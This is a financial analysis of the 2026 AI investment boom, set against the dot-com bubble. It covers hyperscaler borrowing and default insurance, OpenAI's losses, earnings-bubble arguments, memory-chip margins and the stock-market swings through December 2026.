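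Investors were already giving chief executives a reason to consider spending less. On 28 October Oracle, a software and cloud company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres, forecast lower capital spending in its 2029 financial year and limited its extra fundraising before the 2030 financial year to $20 billion. Its shares rose by as much as 13%. Alphabet promised significantly higher spending in 2027, and its shares fell almost 13% the next day. Alphabet had also missed forecasts for revenue and search advertising, so its spending plans were not the only reason for the fall.

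### Bonds and insurance against default

At the end of 2025 the big technology companies were still buying back their own shares, which usually means a company has cash to spare. By June 2026 they were borrowing to build data centres, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Should we fear an artificial intelligence bubble bust?*. TrendForce (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Oracle, Nvidia and SpaceX sold about $244 billion of bonds between January and 9 July, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025.

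Demand for hyperscalers' bonds did not keep up. In a note published on 15 July, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showed that the bonds' cover ratio had fallen from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July (Apollo, 2026). The cover ratio is the value of orders investors place for each dollar of bonds on sale. Over the same period, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds, those of financially sound borrowers, fell by only about half a point, as Ma noted, so investors had not simply lost interest in corporate debt.

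Cover ratios did fall, but Slok's comparison, which shows a drop from 5 to 2, probably exaggerates the decline because it starts from an unusually good month. In early February Oracle received a record $129 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds, a cover ratio of 5.2, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. Amazon's ratio fell less, from 3.2 in March to 2.5 for a $25 billion sale in July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

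A ratio of 2 also means that investors wanted twice as many bonds as were on sale. Amazon could still borrow easily in July, though it had to offer 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of extra yield on its longest-dated bonds. Paying 0.2 points more on the whole $25 billion would have cost $50 million a year, about 0.02% of its $220 billion capital spending. The loop of 2000 began when companies could not raise money at any price they could afford.

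Weaker borrowers faced more risk. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB−, one step above the "junk" grades given to risky borrowers. Oracle had about $130 billion of debt and had spent $23.7 billion more than its operations generated, according to the investment blog Real Investment Advice. Its bond due in 2031 yielded 6.23%, about as much as junk bonds pay.

Investors can insure against a borrower's failure with a credit default swap. The buyer pays a yearly premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. For Oracle the premium rose from under 0.5% of the insured debt in mid-2025 to 2% in late July 2026. A common rule of thumb turns such a premium into a rough chance of default:

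yearly chance of default = premium ÷ share of the debt lost in a default

If lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, an annual premium of 2% implies a 3.3% chance of default each year, or roughly 15% over five years. These estimates are probably too high, because sellers also charge for taking on the risk.

Premiums rose for other hyperscalers as well as Oracle. By September hyperscalers' premiums were about 0.6 percentage points above those of banks, after being almost equal in October 2025, according to 鲍 in *Apollo警告：云计算巨头信用风险悄然攀升*. One harmless explanation is that dealers who handle new bonds buy insurance to protect themselves until they have sold the bonds. Slok rejected this in Apollo's *Hyperscaler CDS Widening Is Not a Dealer Inventory Story*, arguing that banks issue more investment-grade bonds than anyone else, so dealers' purchases should have raised banks' premiums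 too, but those had hardly moved. The argument would be more convincing if banks, like hyperscalers, had suddenly increased their borrowing.

Credit for AI projects was getting cheaper until shortly before the July fall. Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*, reported that in June the data-centre developer Applied Digital borrowed $1.59 billion at 7% for a site that CoreWeave would use, compared with 10% the previous November. By October lenders were nervous again. Dimauro and Hoffman (2026), in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check*, described high interest rates on debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. Two days later Dimauro (2026), in *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*, reported that more investors were buying insurance against defaults by CoreWeave and Oracle. These companies resemble the borrowers of 2000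 more than Amazon or Microsoft does, because they need outside money to keep building.

### Spare capacity at Meta

Meta's plan to rent out spare computing power reminded some investors of dark fibre. The strategist David Woo saw the plan as an admission that Meta had built too much and that its own models were uncompetitive. The fund manager Sam Rahman thought the news was only an excuse for selling shares that too many people already owned. The David Lin Report's *Why Stocks Drop 20% Next* (2026) summarises both views.

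Woo, who was betting against the Nasdaq 100, said AI shares would start to collapse if Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet or Meta gave weak spending plans in the last week of July. None of the four companies gave weak plans.

Meta's later behaviour also counts against Woo's view. It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, 80% more than a year earlier, and in October it raised the lower end of its spending plan for the year. It said that Muse, its AI agent, needed a lot of computing power. A company can have too much capacity for a few months and too little a year later, because data centres open in large blocks.

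But Meta also expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If most of that gain came from using less computing power for each task, Meta would need roughly ten times as much use to keep the same equipment busy. The telecom companies had a similar problem when they correctly predicted that traffic would grow but still built more capacity than they needed.

### OpenAI as a loss-making buyer

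OpenAI has more in common with the cash-burning companies of 2000. It made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). In the second quarter it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09, but costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so the total loss still grew.

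The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in share-based pay, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) noted. Including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Neither figure measures the cash OpenAI used, since share-based pay uses no cash and some bills fall due in other quarters.

Either way, OpenAI needs investors. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off a share listing until at least 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Investors were still willing to fund its losses then, as they had been willing to fund Pets.com's in February 2000.

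If they stopped, the immediate effect on equipment orders would be limited, because OpenAI's quarterly loss equals about 5% of what the four hyperscalers spend in a quarter. The larger risk is to the hyperscalers' plans for the next few years. Woo estimated that about 80% of AI revenue goes to OpenAI and Anthropic, which then pay cloud companies for computing power. If so, hyperscalers are building data centres largely in the hope that these two customers will keep growing. Some big technology companies have also invested in AI start-ups that spend the money on their services. Brent Fredberg of Brandes Investment Partners told Hürriyet Daily News that this circular financing could cause problems later, though he thought the amount of debt was still modest.

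Anthropic's finances were much stronger than OpenAI's. It reported revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. The gap in revenue is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. But Anthropic was close to covering its costs, and few of the start-ups that failed in 2000 got that close.

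### Citi's comparison with the dot-com years

*Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (2026), published by the American bank Citi on 4 August, makes one of the most confident cases against a repeat of 2000. It uses figures for the whole American economy to argue that the AI build-out looks nothing like the debt-funded overbuilding of 1999. The paper's main measures are less reassuring given what they cover.

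Citi presents high-tech growth of 11% a year, against nearly 50% in the dot-com years, as evidence of disciplined capital spending, but these figures measure US production, not spending. They come from the Fed's industrial production index and cover computers, semiconductors and communications equipment. A server that Amazon buys from abroad adds to its capital spending but not to US output, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The index also counts a faster computer as more output, so part of the growth in the 1990s came from rapid improvements in quality.

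Capital spending itself was growing much faster than 11%. The 84% rise at the four hyperscalers is not a fair match for Citi's 50% either, since the older figure covers a whole industry, but it shows that AI spending was not growing at a moderate pace.

Citi also uses lead times, the average number of days ahead that companies commit to capital spending. They shortened in the dot-com years as companies lost confidence, but in July 2026 they were unusually long. The survey behind the figure covers manufacturers, so it leaves out the hyperscalers. Long lead times can come from confidence or from shortages, since a buyer has to order earlier when suppliers are slow. And if lead times shorten only as a boom ends, long ones show that it has not ended yet but are of little use in predicting the following year.

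Long commitments can make a bust worse. By the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion of leases that had not yet begun and other obligations, which together equal about two years of its revenue. Meta owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, but it will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU* (2026) compares such promises to debt, because the companies must keep paying even if cheap open models take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic. Binding contracts help chipmakers in the short term, since customers cannot cancel as easily as Cisco's did, but they leave hyperscalers with more of the risk.

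Citi's evidence on debt is stronger. American companies' interest payments were equal to 1.3% of national output, a 60-year low, compared with an average of 3.1% in the dot-com and housing bubbles. Companies as a group also generated more cash than they invested, while in the dot-com years they had to sell shares and bonds to cover a growing shortfall. This makes widespread corporate bankruptcies unlikely.

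It is weaker evidence about AI companies. Many businesses are still paying the low interest rates they secured years ago, but hyperscalers borrowing in 2026 had to pay current rates. A food company's cash surplus also doesn't help Oracle unless someone lends Oracle the money. Citi acknowledged that some large technology companies had negative free cash flow, and by October Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all did. The four hyperscalers together still had a surplus over the past year, but it was shrinking fast.

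### Xu Liang's five signs of a lasting bust

Xu Liang proposed five signs that the loop of 2000 had started again. They would have to spread through the industry and reinforce one another; trouble at one company would not be enough. By early December 2026 none of the five had clearly appeared, although lenders' behaviour came closest.

| Sign | Evidence and date | Had it appeared? |
|---|---|---|
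| Several cloud companies cut AI spending for at least two quarters in a row, citing weak AI revenue or idle equipment | Spending plans rose in July and barely changed in October; Microsoft's small cut was due to late deliveries | No |
| Rental prices for AI chips and the share of chips in use both fall, even as usage grows | Meta's spare capacity on 1 July; on 28 October Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply | No, only a hint |
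| Chip and equipment makers face cancelled orders, rising inventories and slower payment | Microsoft's new commercial bookings were down 12% on 28 October, but these are orders for its own services | No clear evidence |
| Customers that rely on outside money default or stop expanding | Oracle's downgrade in July; wary lenders and costlier default insurance on 13 and 15 October | Partly: credit became dearer |
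| Falling share prices lead to layoffs, spending cuts, profit warnings and write-downs that feed on each other | Chip shares fell further in the autumn, but in October hyperscalers planned to spend more in 2027 | No |

Xu's second sign was prices falling faster than usage grows. OpenAI cut its prices, but its revenue still rose by almost half in the quarter, which suggests that usage grew faster than prices fell. If its average price had dropped by 30%, for example, customers would have had to buy more than twice as much to produce that increase.

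Credit is harder to judge. Xu wrote that a wider gap between the interest rates that risky and safe borrowers pay would spread trouble along the supply chain, and costlier insurance is an early stage of that. But the October reports were about lenders asking for better terms, and OpenAI was still raising money in November. In 2000, the companies that had bought equipment with investors' money could no longer raise any.

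Alphabet lost $8.7 billion in the third quarter as its investments in other companies fell in value, which helped push its profit below that of a year earlier. It kept its spending plan unchanged, so the loss did not affect its suppliers.

The signs are more useful for confirming a bust than for warning investors in time to avoid it. Cisco's revenue did not fall until early 2001, after the Nasdaq had lost half its value. Xu's first sign is even slower because it requires two consecutive quarters of cuts. None of the four hyperscalers had made such a cut by October 2026. Even if the cuts began with their January 2027 results, the sign could not be complete until their April results.

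## Share prices and profit forecasts compared with 1999

None of Xu Liang's signs of a bust had clearly appeared by early December 2026, which bulls explained by pointing out that the companies leading the AI boom were profitable. Many favourites of 1999 had no profits. In July 2026, Nvidia's quarterly revenue was approaching $100 billion (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia shrugs off HBM shortage, bets on AI infrastructure*), and the memory maker SK Hynix had an operating margin of 76%.

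Bears replied that the boom might have inflated the profits themselves. Analysts call this an earnings bubble, in which overpriced shares look cheap or fairly priced only because current or forecast profits are too high to last.

### Price-earnings ratios in 2000 and 2026

Technology shares traded at 25 times forecast earnings in 2026, compared with 58 times at the dot-com peak, by LPL's figures. Profits would have to come in 57% below forecast for a 2026 buyer to have paid 58 times actual earnings. That is a wide margin for a company with steady sales, but less reassuring for Micron, whose earnings per share had been 92% lower a year earlier.

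The S&P 500 stood at 20.5 times forecast earnings on 2 July, according to 金融界's *AI狂潮掩盖危险信号* (2026). The ratio had been 22.4 a year before, so shares became cheaper on this measure even though the index rose 20%.

Times of Oman's *Goldman Sachs sees no valuation bubble in technology* (2026) summarises similar findings by Goldman Sachs. The five largest American companies had a P/E only slightly above that of the other 495 in the S&P 500, after trading at a premium since 2017. Software shares worldwide had a P/E about 20% higher than the market's, compared with nearly 200% higher at the start of the century. If the market's P/E is 20, a 20% premium means a P/E of 24 and a 200% premium means 60.

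Average P/E ratios from 1999 may understate how expensive investors' favourite shares were. These averages usually leave out companies that lose money, because such companies have no meaningful P/E.

Other measures give the bears more support:

| | Dot-com boom | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward P/E of technology shares | 58 | 25 |
| P/E premium of software shares worldwide | nearly 200% | about 20% |
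| CAPE of the S&P 500 | 44 | about 41 |
| Analysts' forecast of long-term yearly earnings growth, S&P 500 | 18.6% | 20.2% |

CAPE and the forward P/E lead to different conclusions because profits had risen fast and analysts expected them to keep rising. The growth forecasts come from Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management, whose argument appears in Lichtenberg (2026), *‘Yet another way in which 2026 is looking like 1999’*. Analysts were more optimistic about profits in 2026 than in 2000.

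The premium on the largest companies also depends on the measure. David Kelly, a strategist at JPMorgan Asset Management, reported at the start of June that the ten largest companies made up 41% of the S&P 500's value and 33% of its earnings. Those percentages imply that the ten had a P/E about 40% above that of the rest of the index. Kelly's figure doesn't contradict Goldman's, because it covers ten companies rather than five and dates from before the July fall, but it makes the largest companies look more expensive.

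### How an earnings bubble works

Suppose a share costs 150, and the company earns 10 a share on sales of 50 a share. Its profit margin is 20% and its P/E is 15, which looks reasonable. If competition then halves the margin to 10% while sales stay the same, earnings fall to 5 a share, and the P/E at a price of 150 rises to 30. If investors will still pay only 15 times earnings, the price falls to 75, and someone who bought at 150 loses half their money even though the P/E they paid was not high.

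When a valuation bubble bursts, share prices fall even if earnings don't. A share with earnings of 10 and a P/E of 60 costs 600, and it falls to 150 if the P/E drops to 15. Earnings and the P/E can also fall together. A share with earnings of 10 and a P/E of 15 would fall from 150 to 50 if its earnings halved and nervous investors would then pay only 10 times earnings.

Peter Oppenheimer, Goldman's chief global equity strategist, saw no valuation bubble in technology but wrote on 3 August that "there may be an earnings bubble", according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Wall Street's bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*. The headline makes Oppenheimer sound more worried than he was. He thought that share prices already reflected much of the concern and that some shares were becoming good value.

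Goldman had some evidence for this. Technology profits had grown faster over ten years than at the peak around 2000, but share prices implied much less future growth than they had then, although analysts were forecasting more. Investors had also begun moving away from the largest companies. For the first time since 2009, a version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally had beaten the ordinary index by more than 7.3%.

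Other analysts thought investors had not been cautious enough. Peter Berezin, chief strategist at BCA Research, compared the situation with that of banks and housebuilders before the 2008 financial crisis, when low P/Es hid the fact that their profits could not last. He said earnings bubbles are common in boom-and-bust industries such as airlines, shipping and semiconductors, and that shares could fall by 30% to 50% when this one burst. 赵颖 (2026) reported his views alongside a more extreme calculation in *华尔街分析师警告：美股正形成“双重泡沫”* ("Wall Street analysts warn of a 'double bubble' in American shares").

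Joachim Klement and Francisca Reis of the investment bank Panmure Liberum estimated that the S&P 500's CAPE would be 67.6 instead of 41 if earnings growth returned to normal. That would be higher than in any previous American bubble.

For CAPE to rise from 41 to 67.6 at the same share prices, average earnings over the past ten years would have to be 39% lower. Even if the latest year's earnings were twice the ten-year average, removing them entirely would raise CAPE only to about 51. Klement and Reis must therefore have marked down several years of profits, including much that companies earned before AI spending took off. An upward adjustment is plausible, since unusually high recent profits do make CAPE look lower, but 67.6 is too high to be a fair estimate of AI's effect. Klement accepted that periods of rapid profit growth often last longer than investors expect and that this one could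 continue for years.

### The forecasts of July 2026

On 3 July The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of ‘earnings bubble’* (2026) reported that analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to grow by 25% over the coming year. A Chinese report from the same day, 中财网's *华尔街盈利预期持续飙升，市场担忧出现“盈利泡沫”* (2026), said analysts had raised their forecasts by nearly 20% in six months, the largest increase since 2021.

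Ben Inker of the investment firm GMO said that profit forecasts had previously risen this fast only in recoveries from a crisis. Profits start from a low level in a recovery, so a large percentage increase may only bring them back to normal, whereas in 2026 they started from a record high.

The rising forecasts also explain why the S&P 500 seemed to get cheaper. If the index rises 20% and its forward P/E falls from 22.4 to 20.5, forecast earnings must have risen about 31%. The lower P/E is reassuring only if those forecasts are right. Sarah Ketterer, who runs the investment firm Causeway, warned that a low P/E is no reason to buy if it means profits are about to peak.

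Lamont calculated that since 1985 analysts' long-term forecasts for S&P 500 companies had averaged about 13% earnings growth a year, while actual growth had averaged about 7%. Over five years, earnings of 100 would grow to 140 at 7%, 184 at 13% and 251 at the 20.2% that analysts expected in 2026. If earnings grew at 7% instead of 20.2%, they would be 44% below the forecast in 2031.

Lamont drew on research by the economists Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Rafael La Porta and Andrei Shleifer, who found that when profits are good, investors expect the same growth to continue. Shareholders who expected this were disappointed after 2000. But investors can be too optimistic on average without every high forecast being wrong, and S&P 500 profits were on course to grow by more than 10% for the seventh quarter in a row.

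One disappointing year would do little harm to the whole index. If earnings grew by 7% instead of 25%, a share bought at 20.5 times forecast earnings would turn out to have cost 24 times actual earnings. The bears' case depends on profits falling, or growing slowly for several years. Michel Lerner, who heads the UBS research service HOLT, expected good results soon and disappointment later. He thought investors had priced shares all along the AI supply chain as if exceptional profits would last, and that companies were very unlikely to sustain them.

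### Why spending on equipment raises profits at first

Part of the growth in American profits came from how companies account for data centres. A chipmaker records the whole sale at once, while the hyperscaler spreads the cost over several years. Suppose hyperscalers buy $60 billion of equipment every year, the suppliers spend $20 billion making it, and it lasts six years. Before counting anything the hyperscalers earn from AI, total profits change as follows, in billions of dollars:

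| Year | Suppliers' profit | Hyperscalers' equipment cost | Change in total profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 5 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | −20 |

In this example, spending never falls, but a gain of $30 billion turns into a continuing loss of $20 billion a year, which is what the equipment costs to make. Companies can avoid the decline only by spending more every year or by earning enough from AI to cover the cost.

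Hyperscalers spend cash much sooner than the cost appears in their profits. Bank of America expected their free cash flow to fall from $240 billion in 2024 to minus $180 billion in 2027, according to 卜 (2026), *美银Hartnett：AI与ABB的矛盾正在引爆*.

Some people doubted that AI earnings would arrive in time. James Covello, Goldman's head of global equity research, said in early June that AI investors had moved further from making money over the previous two years. The software engineer Benjamin Horne argued that OpenAI and Anthropic sold much of their computing below cost, and that a large part of the demand would vanish if customers had to pay the full cost. Anthropic was close to covering its costs, which weakens Horne's argument, but OpenAI's heavy losses support it.

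### Memory chips as the hard case

Memory makers sell similar products, so their prices depend on whether supply is short. In a shortage, customers bid prices up, and the extra money is nearly all profit because the chips cost no more to make. The makers use it to build factories, which take years to complete. When several factories open around the same time, supply overtakes demand, prices collapse, and makers cut back until the next shortage.

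SK Hynix's results for the second quarter of 2026 are typical of a severe shortage. Its revenue rose 257% from a year earlier to 79.3 trillion won, and its operating profit rose 557% to 60.5 trillion won ($41.6 billion), according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix Q2 profit reaches $41.6 bil., up 557%*. Costs therefore rose by only 44%. The operating margin of 76% was the highest in the company's history, up from about 72% in the previous quarter, when revenue and profit set records, and 41% a year earlier.

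A margin that high could shrink sharply if chip prices fell. For every 100 of sales, SK Hynix had costs of 24 and a profit of 76. If it sold the same number of chips at half the price, revenue would be 50 and profit 26, a drop of two-thirds. A price fall of 76% would eliminate the profit, and a fall of 84%, like that in DRAM prices in 1996, would cause a loss. In practice the company would lower its costs as its technology improved, so it could withstand a somewhat larger price fall than these figures suggest.

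SK Hynix's P/E is as little help as Micron's. At the close on 29 July, the company was worth 1,023 trillion won. That was about 4 times its operating profit if it repeated the second quarter for a year, but 28 times if profit returned to its level a year earlier. The net profit of 93.9 trillion won is even less useful because it exceeded revenue, so it must include large gains from something other than selling chips. 박 and 권 (2026) gave the net margin as 118% in *SK하이닉스, 영업이익률 76% 역대 최고…AI 메모리로 수익성 '신기록'*.

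### A sixfold profit and a falling share price

SK Hynix's shares fell 46.9% between 22 June and 28 July, according to 郑 (2026), *SK海力士二季度营业利润大涨557%，但未及市场预期*. The company published its results the next morning. Its shares rose to 1,619,000 won, about 4% above the previous close, then fell to 1,246,000 won, about 20% below it, according to 권 (2026), *한 달 만에 시총 1000조원 내준 SK하이닉스…최대 실적에도 시장 '실망'*. They closed down 9%. The 19% drop that Axios reported is consistent with the day's low.

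SK Hynix's operating profit was 4.1% below analysts' expectations, according to 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스, 2분기 영업이익 60.5조원 사상 최대…컨센은 하회*. ANI's *SK hynix Shares Tumble on Record Profit* (2026) reports the company's explanation that some high-value products would ship later in the year. Its average DRAM price had therefore risen by only about 30% in the quarter. The company also sells a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside AI chips. Customers agree HBM prices in advance, so the company gained less from the sudden rise in ordinary DRAM prices. Shareholders had also hoped for a bigger dividend or share buybacks, but the company announced neither.

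None of this explains why SK Hynix lost about half its market value in a month. The loss was roughly 1,000 trillion won, equal to four years of operating profit at the second-quarter rate. Forced selling by Korean savers and by Aschenbrenner's fund explains part of the fall. The rest suggests that investors had become less optimistic about profits in 2027 and later, and a good quarter in 2026 could not reassure them about those years.

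### Huang's argument that demand would keep growing

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was the best-known advocate of the view that AI had changed the memory cycle. In early June SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had halved one kind of memory in its next server racks, and Micron's shares slumped on 5 June. Huang denied that demand was weakening and said he saw no end to the shortage, according to TechNews' *打臉輝達記憶體需求砍半傳聞* (2026). In July he said that Nvidia's growth was still accelerating, and he was counting on the construction of AI infrastructure to sustain it.

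SK Hynix similarly said that large technology companies could pay for their data centres because AI services were bringing in revenue, and that demand had spread from HBM to every kind of memory. Xinhua's *S. Korea's memory chipmaker SK hynix posts record earnings in Q2* (2026) reported that the company had also signed long-term agreements with about ten customers. Micron had at least six such agreements. In earlier cycles, memory makers had less assurance that they could sell a new factory's output.

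The agreements are useful evidence, but some are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In July the two South Korean memory makers reached $950 billion of five-year supply deals in America. Yicai noted that these were statements of intent and included chips from factories that had not been built. A contract that fixes the quantity protects a maker's margin only if it also fixes the price.

High profits were meanwhile leading to more supply, as they usually do. SK Hynix planned to spend between 45 and 50 trillion won in 2026, more than $30 billion. It was speeding up production at one new plant and preparing to open another in Yongin in early 2027. The company expected demand for DRAM to grow by about 25% in 2026. Its own revenue had more than tripled, so most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices. New factories can lower those prices even when demand keeps growing.

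Huang knows more than almost anyone about how much memory AI systems will need, because Nvidia buys so much of it. He also sells the chips that the memory is used with, and his customers and shareholders want to hear that the boom will last. But a buyer gains nothing in price negotiations by saying supplies will stay short, which makes his statement somewhat more credible.

Huang became more specific in October, when he told CNBC that he did not expect supply to exceed demand by 2029. Memory shares were falling at the time over weaker demand and competition from the Chinese maker CXMT, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Does Not Expect Memory Supply to Outrun Demand by 2029* (2026). Even if Huang is right, margins could shrink well before 2029. Prices start to fall when a shortage eases, so a maker with a 76% margin can lose a lot of profit without a surplus.

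### Raedler on margins and the risk premium

Sebastian Raedler, head of European equity strategy at Bank of America, saw the same danger outside the chip industry. In July he said investors' expectations for profit margins and five-year earnings growth were at record highs, while the risk premium was at a 20-year low. 金融界's *美银策略师：市场正无视风险，警惕AI投资反噬* (2026) ("Bank of America strategist: the market is ignoring risk") reported the warning.

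The risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors demand for owning shares instead of safe government bonds. For a company whose payments to shareholders grow at a steady rate, a simple formula links it to the share price:

price = next year's payment ÷ (bond yield + risk premium − growth rate)

With a payment of 5, a bond yield of 5%, a risk premium of 3% and growth of 4%, the share is worth 125. If investors become more nervous and want a premium of 4%, the value falls to 100. If they also lower their growth forecast to 3%, it falls to 83, a third less than at the start, even though the company's current profit has not changed. High growth forecasts and a low risk premium both raise share prices, so a market that has both can fall a long way when investors lose confidence.

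American figures gave some support to Raedler's worry. At 20.5 times forecast earnings, $100 of shares in the S&P 500 represented about $4.90 of expected annual profit. At the end of July, $100 of 30-year government bonds paid about $5.24 a year, so shareholders needed profits to grow if they were to match the bonds' return. They could reasonably expect some growth, because profits, unlike the interest on most bonds, tend to rise with inflation.

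Raedler's own forecast was fairly mild, a fall of 7% to 8%. 金融界 applied it to American shares, but SBC TV's *Ευρωπαϊκές μετοχές: Η BofA βλέπει πτώση έως 8%* (2026) had reported earlier in the month that it was for the Stoxx 600, a European index, which fits his job better. His team is usually pessimistic, as Reuters' *Better growth won’t help European stocks, BofA says* (2026) pointed out, so its warning carries less weight than one from a usually bullish bank would.

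### Results and forecasts after July

There was no general collapse in company profits in the rest of 2026. The largest surprise was Alphabet, whose third-quarter profit was lower than a year earlier, partly because its investments in other companies had lost value. Gains on such investments can make profits look stronger in a boom, and they reverse when prices drop, regardless of how the main business performs.

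Forecasts became less ambitious but stayed high. On 18 September Ben Snider, another Goldman strategist, said fears of an earnings bubble were overblown. He expected profits to grow by 19% in 2027 and 17% in 2028, according to International Business Times' *There Is Talk In The Markets About An 'Earnings Bubble'* (2026). Profits in 2028 would then be 39% higher than in 2026. Snider also thought the boost from AI investment would begin to fade in 2027 even if capital spending kept rising, as in the example of the $60 billion of equipment.

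Snider and Oppenheimer disagreed less than it appears from the headlines. Oppenheimer was writing about technology, where chipmakers' margins may well be too high to last, while Snider was forecasting the total profits of American companies, which can keep growing even as memory makers earn less. Snider expected the S&P 500 to reach 8,700 in 2027, a gain of about 14%. Profits were expected to grow faster, by 19%, so even this optimistic forecast allowed for a slightly lower P/E.

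Strong results could not show whether there was an earnings bubble, because profits are also high during one. They do count against the bearish forecast that profits would fall in 2026. The claim that memory margins are unsustainable will be easier to test once new supply arrives, beginning with SK Hynix's Yongin plant in early 2027.

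## How well the comparisons predicted what followed

New factories will put pressure on the memory makers' margins in 2027, but investors could start checking the three comparisons against share prices within weeks of the July fall. The comparison with mid-1996 implied that shares would recover by the end of the year and keep rising for years, though perhaps without the memory makers. The match with August 1998, taken literally, implied another steep fall until early October and new records by the turn of the year. The comparison with the spring of 2000 implied strong rallies that would end below the old record.

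Until October the market looked most like 1996. By early December it did not fit any of the three dates well.

### Records in October and a slump in November

The Dow set a record on 5 August. Rising oil prices drove shares down in early September, but shares regained much of the loss when oil prices eased, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 9/11/2026* (2026). The Federal Reserve raised interest rates that month. Even so, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite closed at records on 6 October, as The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026) reported.

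A few very large companies produced most of this rally, which *S&P 500 closes above 7,800 for the first time* (Randall, 2026) described as narrow. The Dow was still 5% below its August peak. The SOX had ended July 23% below its June record and never got back to it. *S&P 500 pulls within 1.2% of its all-time high* (Choe, 2026) reported that the index came that close on 27 October although most of its shares fell that day. AI shares had been swinging for weeks because investors worried about the rising cost of borrowing for data centres and chips.

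The slump came after the American midterm elections of 3 November. Two days later the SOX fell 12.25%, more than twice its loss on the worst days of early July, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026). The economist Dean Baker thought voters had given the AI industry "a good kick in the face". His *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (2026) listed the week's share price changes. Micron lost 22%, Nebius 16%, CoreWeave 15.4% and Oracle 11.2%, while Amazon gained 7.9% and Microsoft 1.7%. Investors were selling the suppliers and the companies that depend on borrowed money, but not those with large profits from other businesses.

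Nvidia then briefly lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The company had been financing customers and start-ups, and *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), which declared that the bubble had finally popped, said investors expected the interim chief, Colette Kress, to do less of this. This worry has a close precedent in 2000, because Cisco and Lucent had also helped customers pay for equipment. *AI stocks suffer their worst beating in years* (Mark, 2026) noted that the S&P 500 fell every day in the week to 20 November.

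Huang's return on 23 November lifted chip shares for one day. On 24 November the SOX dropped 7.9%, to 40% below its June record, and Anthropic's newly listed shares fell below their issue price, 赵 reported. Buyers came back later that week, which was the market's best in more than a year, according to Troise (2026) in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were still heading for their worst November since 2008. Chip shares lost more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen so far in two consecutive months, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*.

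| Close in 2026 | S&P 500 | Change from 6 October | Nasdaq Composite | Change from 6 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 October | 7,818.95 | – | 27,599.79 | – |
| 27 November | 7,298.34 | −6.7% | 24,129.50 | −12.6% |
| 1 December | 7,404.20 | −5.3% | 24,800.05 | −10.1% |
| 4 December | 7,297.07 | −6.7% | 24,186.78 | −12.4% |

On 1 December, technology analyst Luke Lango said sellers were running out of ammunition (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026). Three days later, the press reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia fell 7.8% the same day, partly on news that it would probably miss the deadline for its quarterly report (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026). The SOX fell 6.4%, a day after passing 10,000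 (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026). Even so, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell (Associated Press, *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain*, 2026).

That put the SOX at roughly 9,400, about a third below its June record and about a third above its 2025 close. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026) gives that close as 7,083.

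### How each date did

Taken literally, the comparison with August 1998 predicted events in the wrong order. By the Bespoke chart's count of trading days, 6 October 2026 corresponds to 13 October 1998, three sessions after the Nasdaq's low, but in 2026 the index set a record that day. Early December 2026 corresponds to mid-December 1998, when the Nasdaq had regained its July level, but in 2026 it was in a correction.

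CJ Brott drew a looser lesson from the chart, that a technology boom can survive a violent correction. The October records support this for the American market as a whole, but not for chipmakers' shares, which were the ones that had crashed.

The bubble-like rise that the broker Guosen expected after the correction did not happen either. The S&P 500 gained only 5% between 30 July and 6 October and then lost all of that gain.

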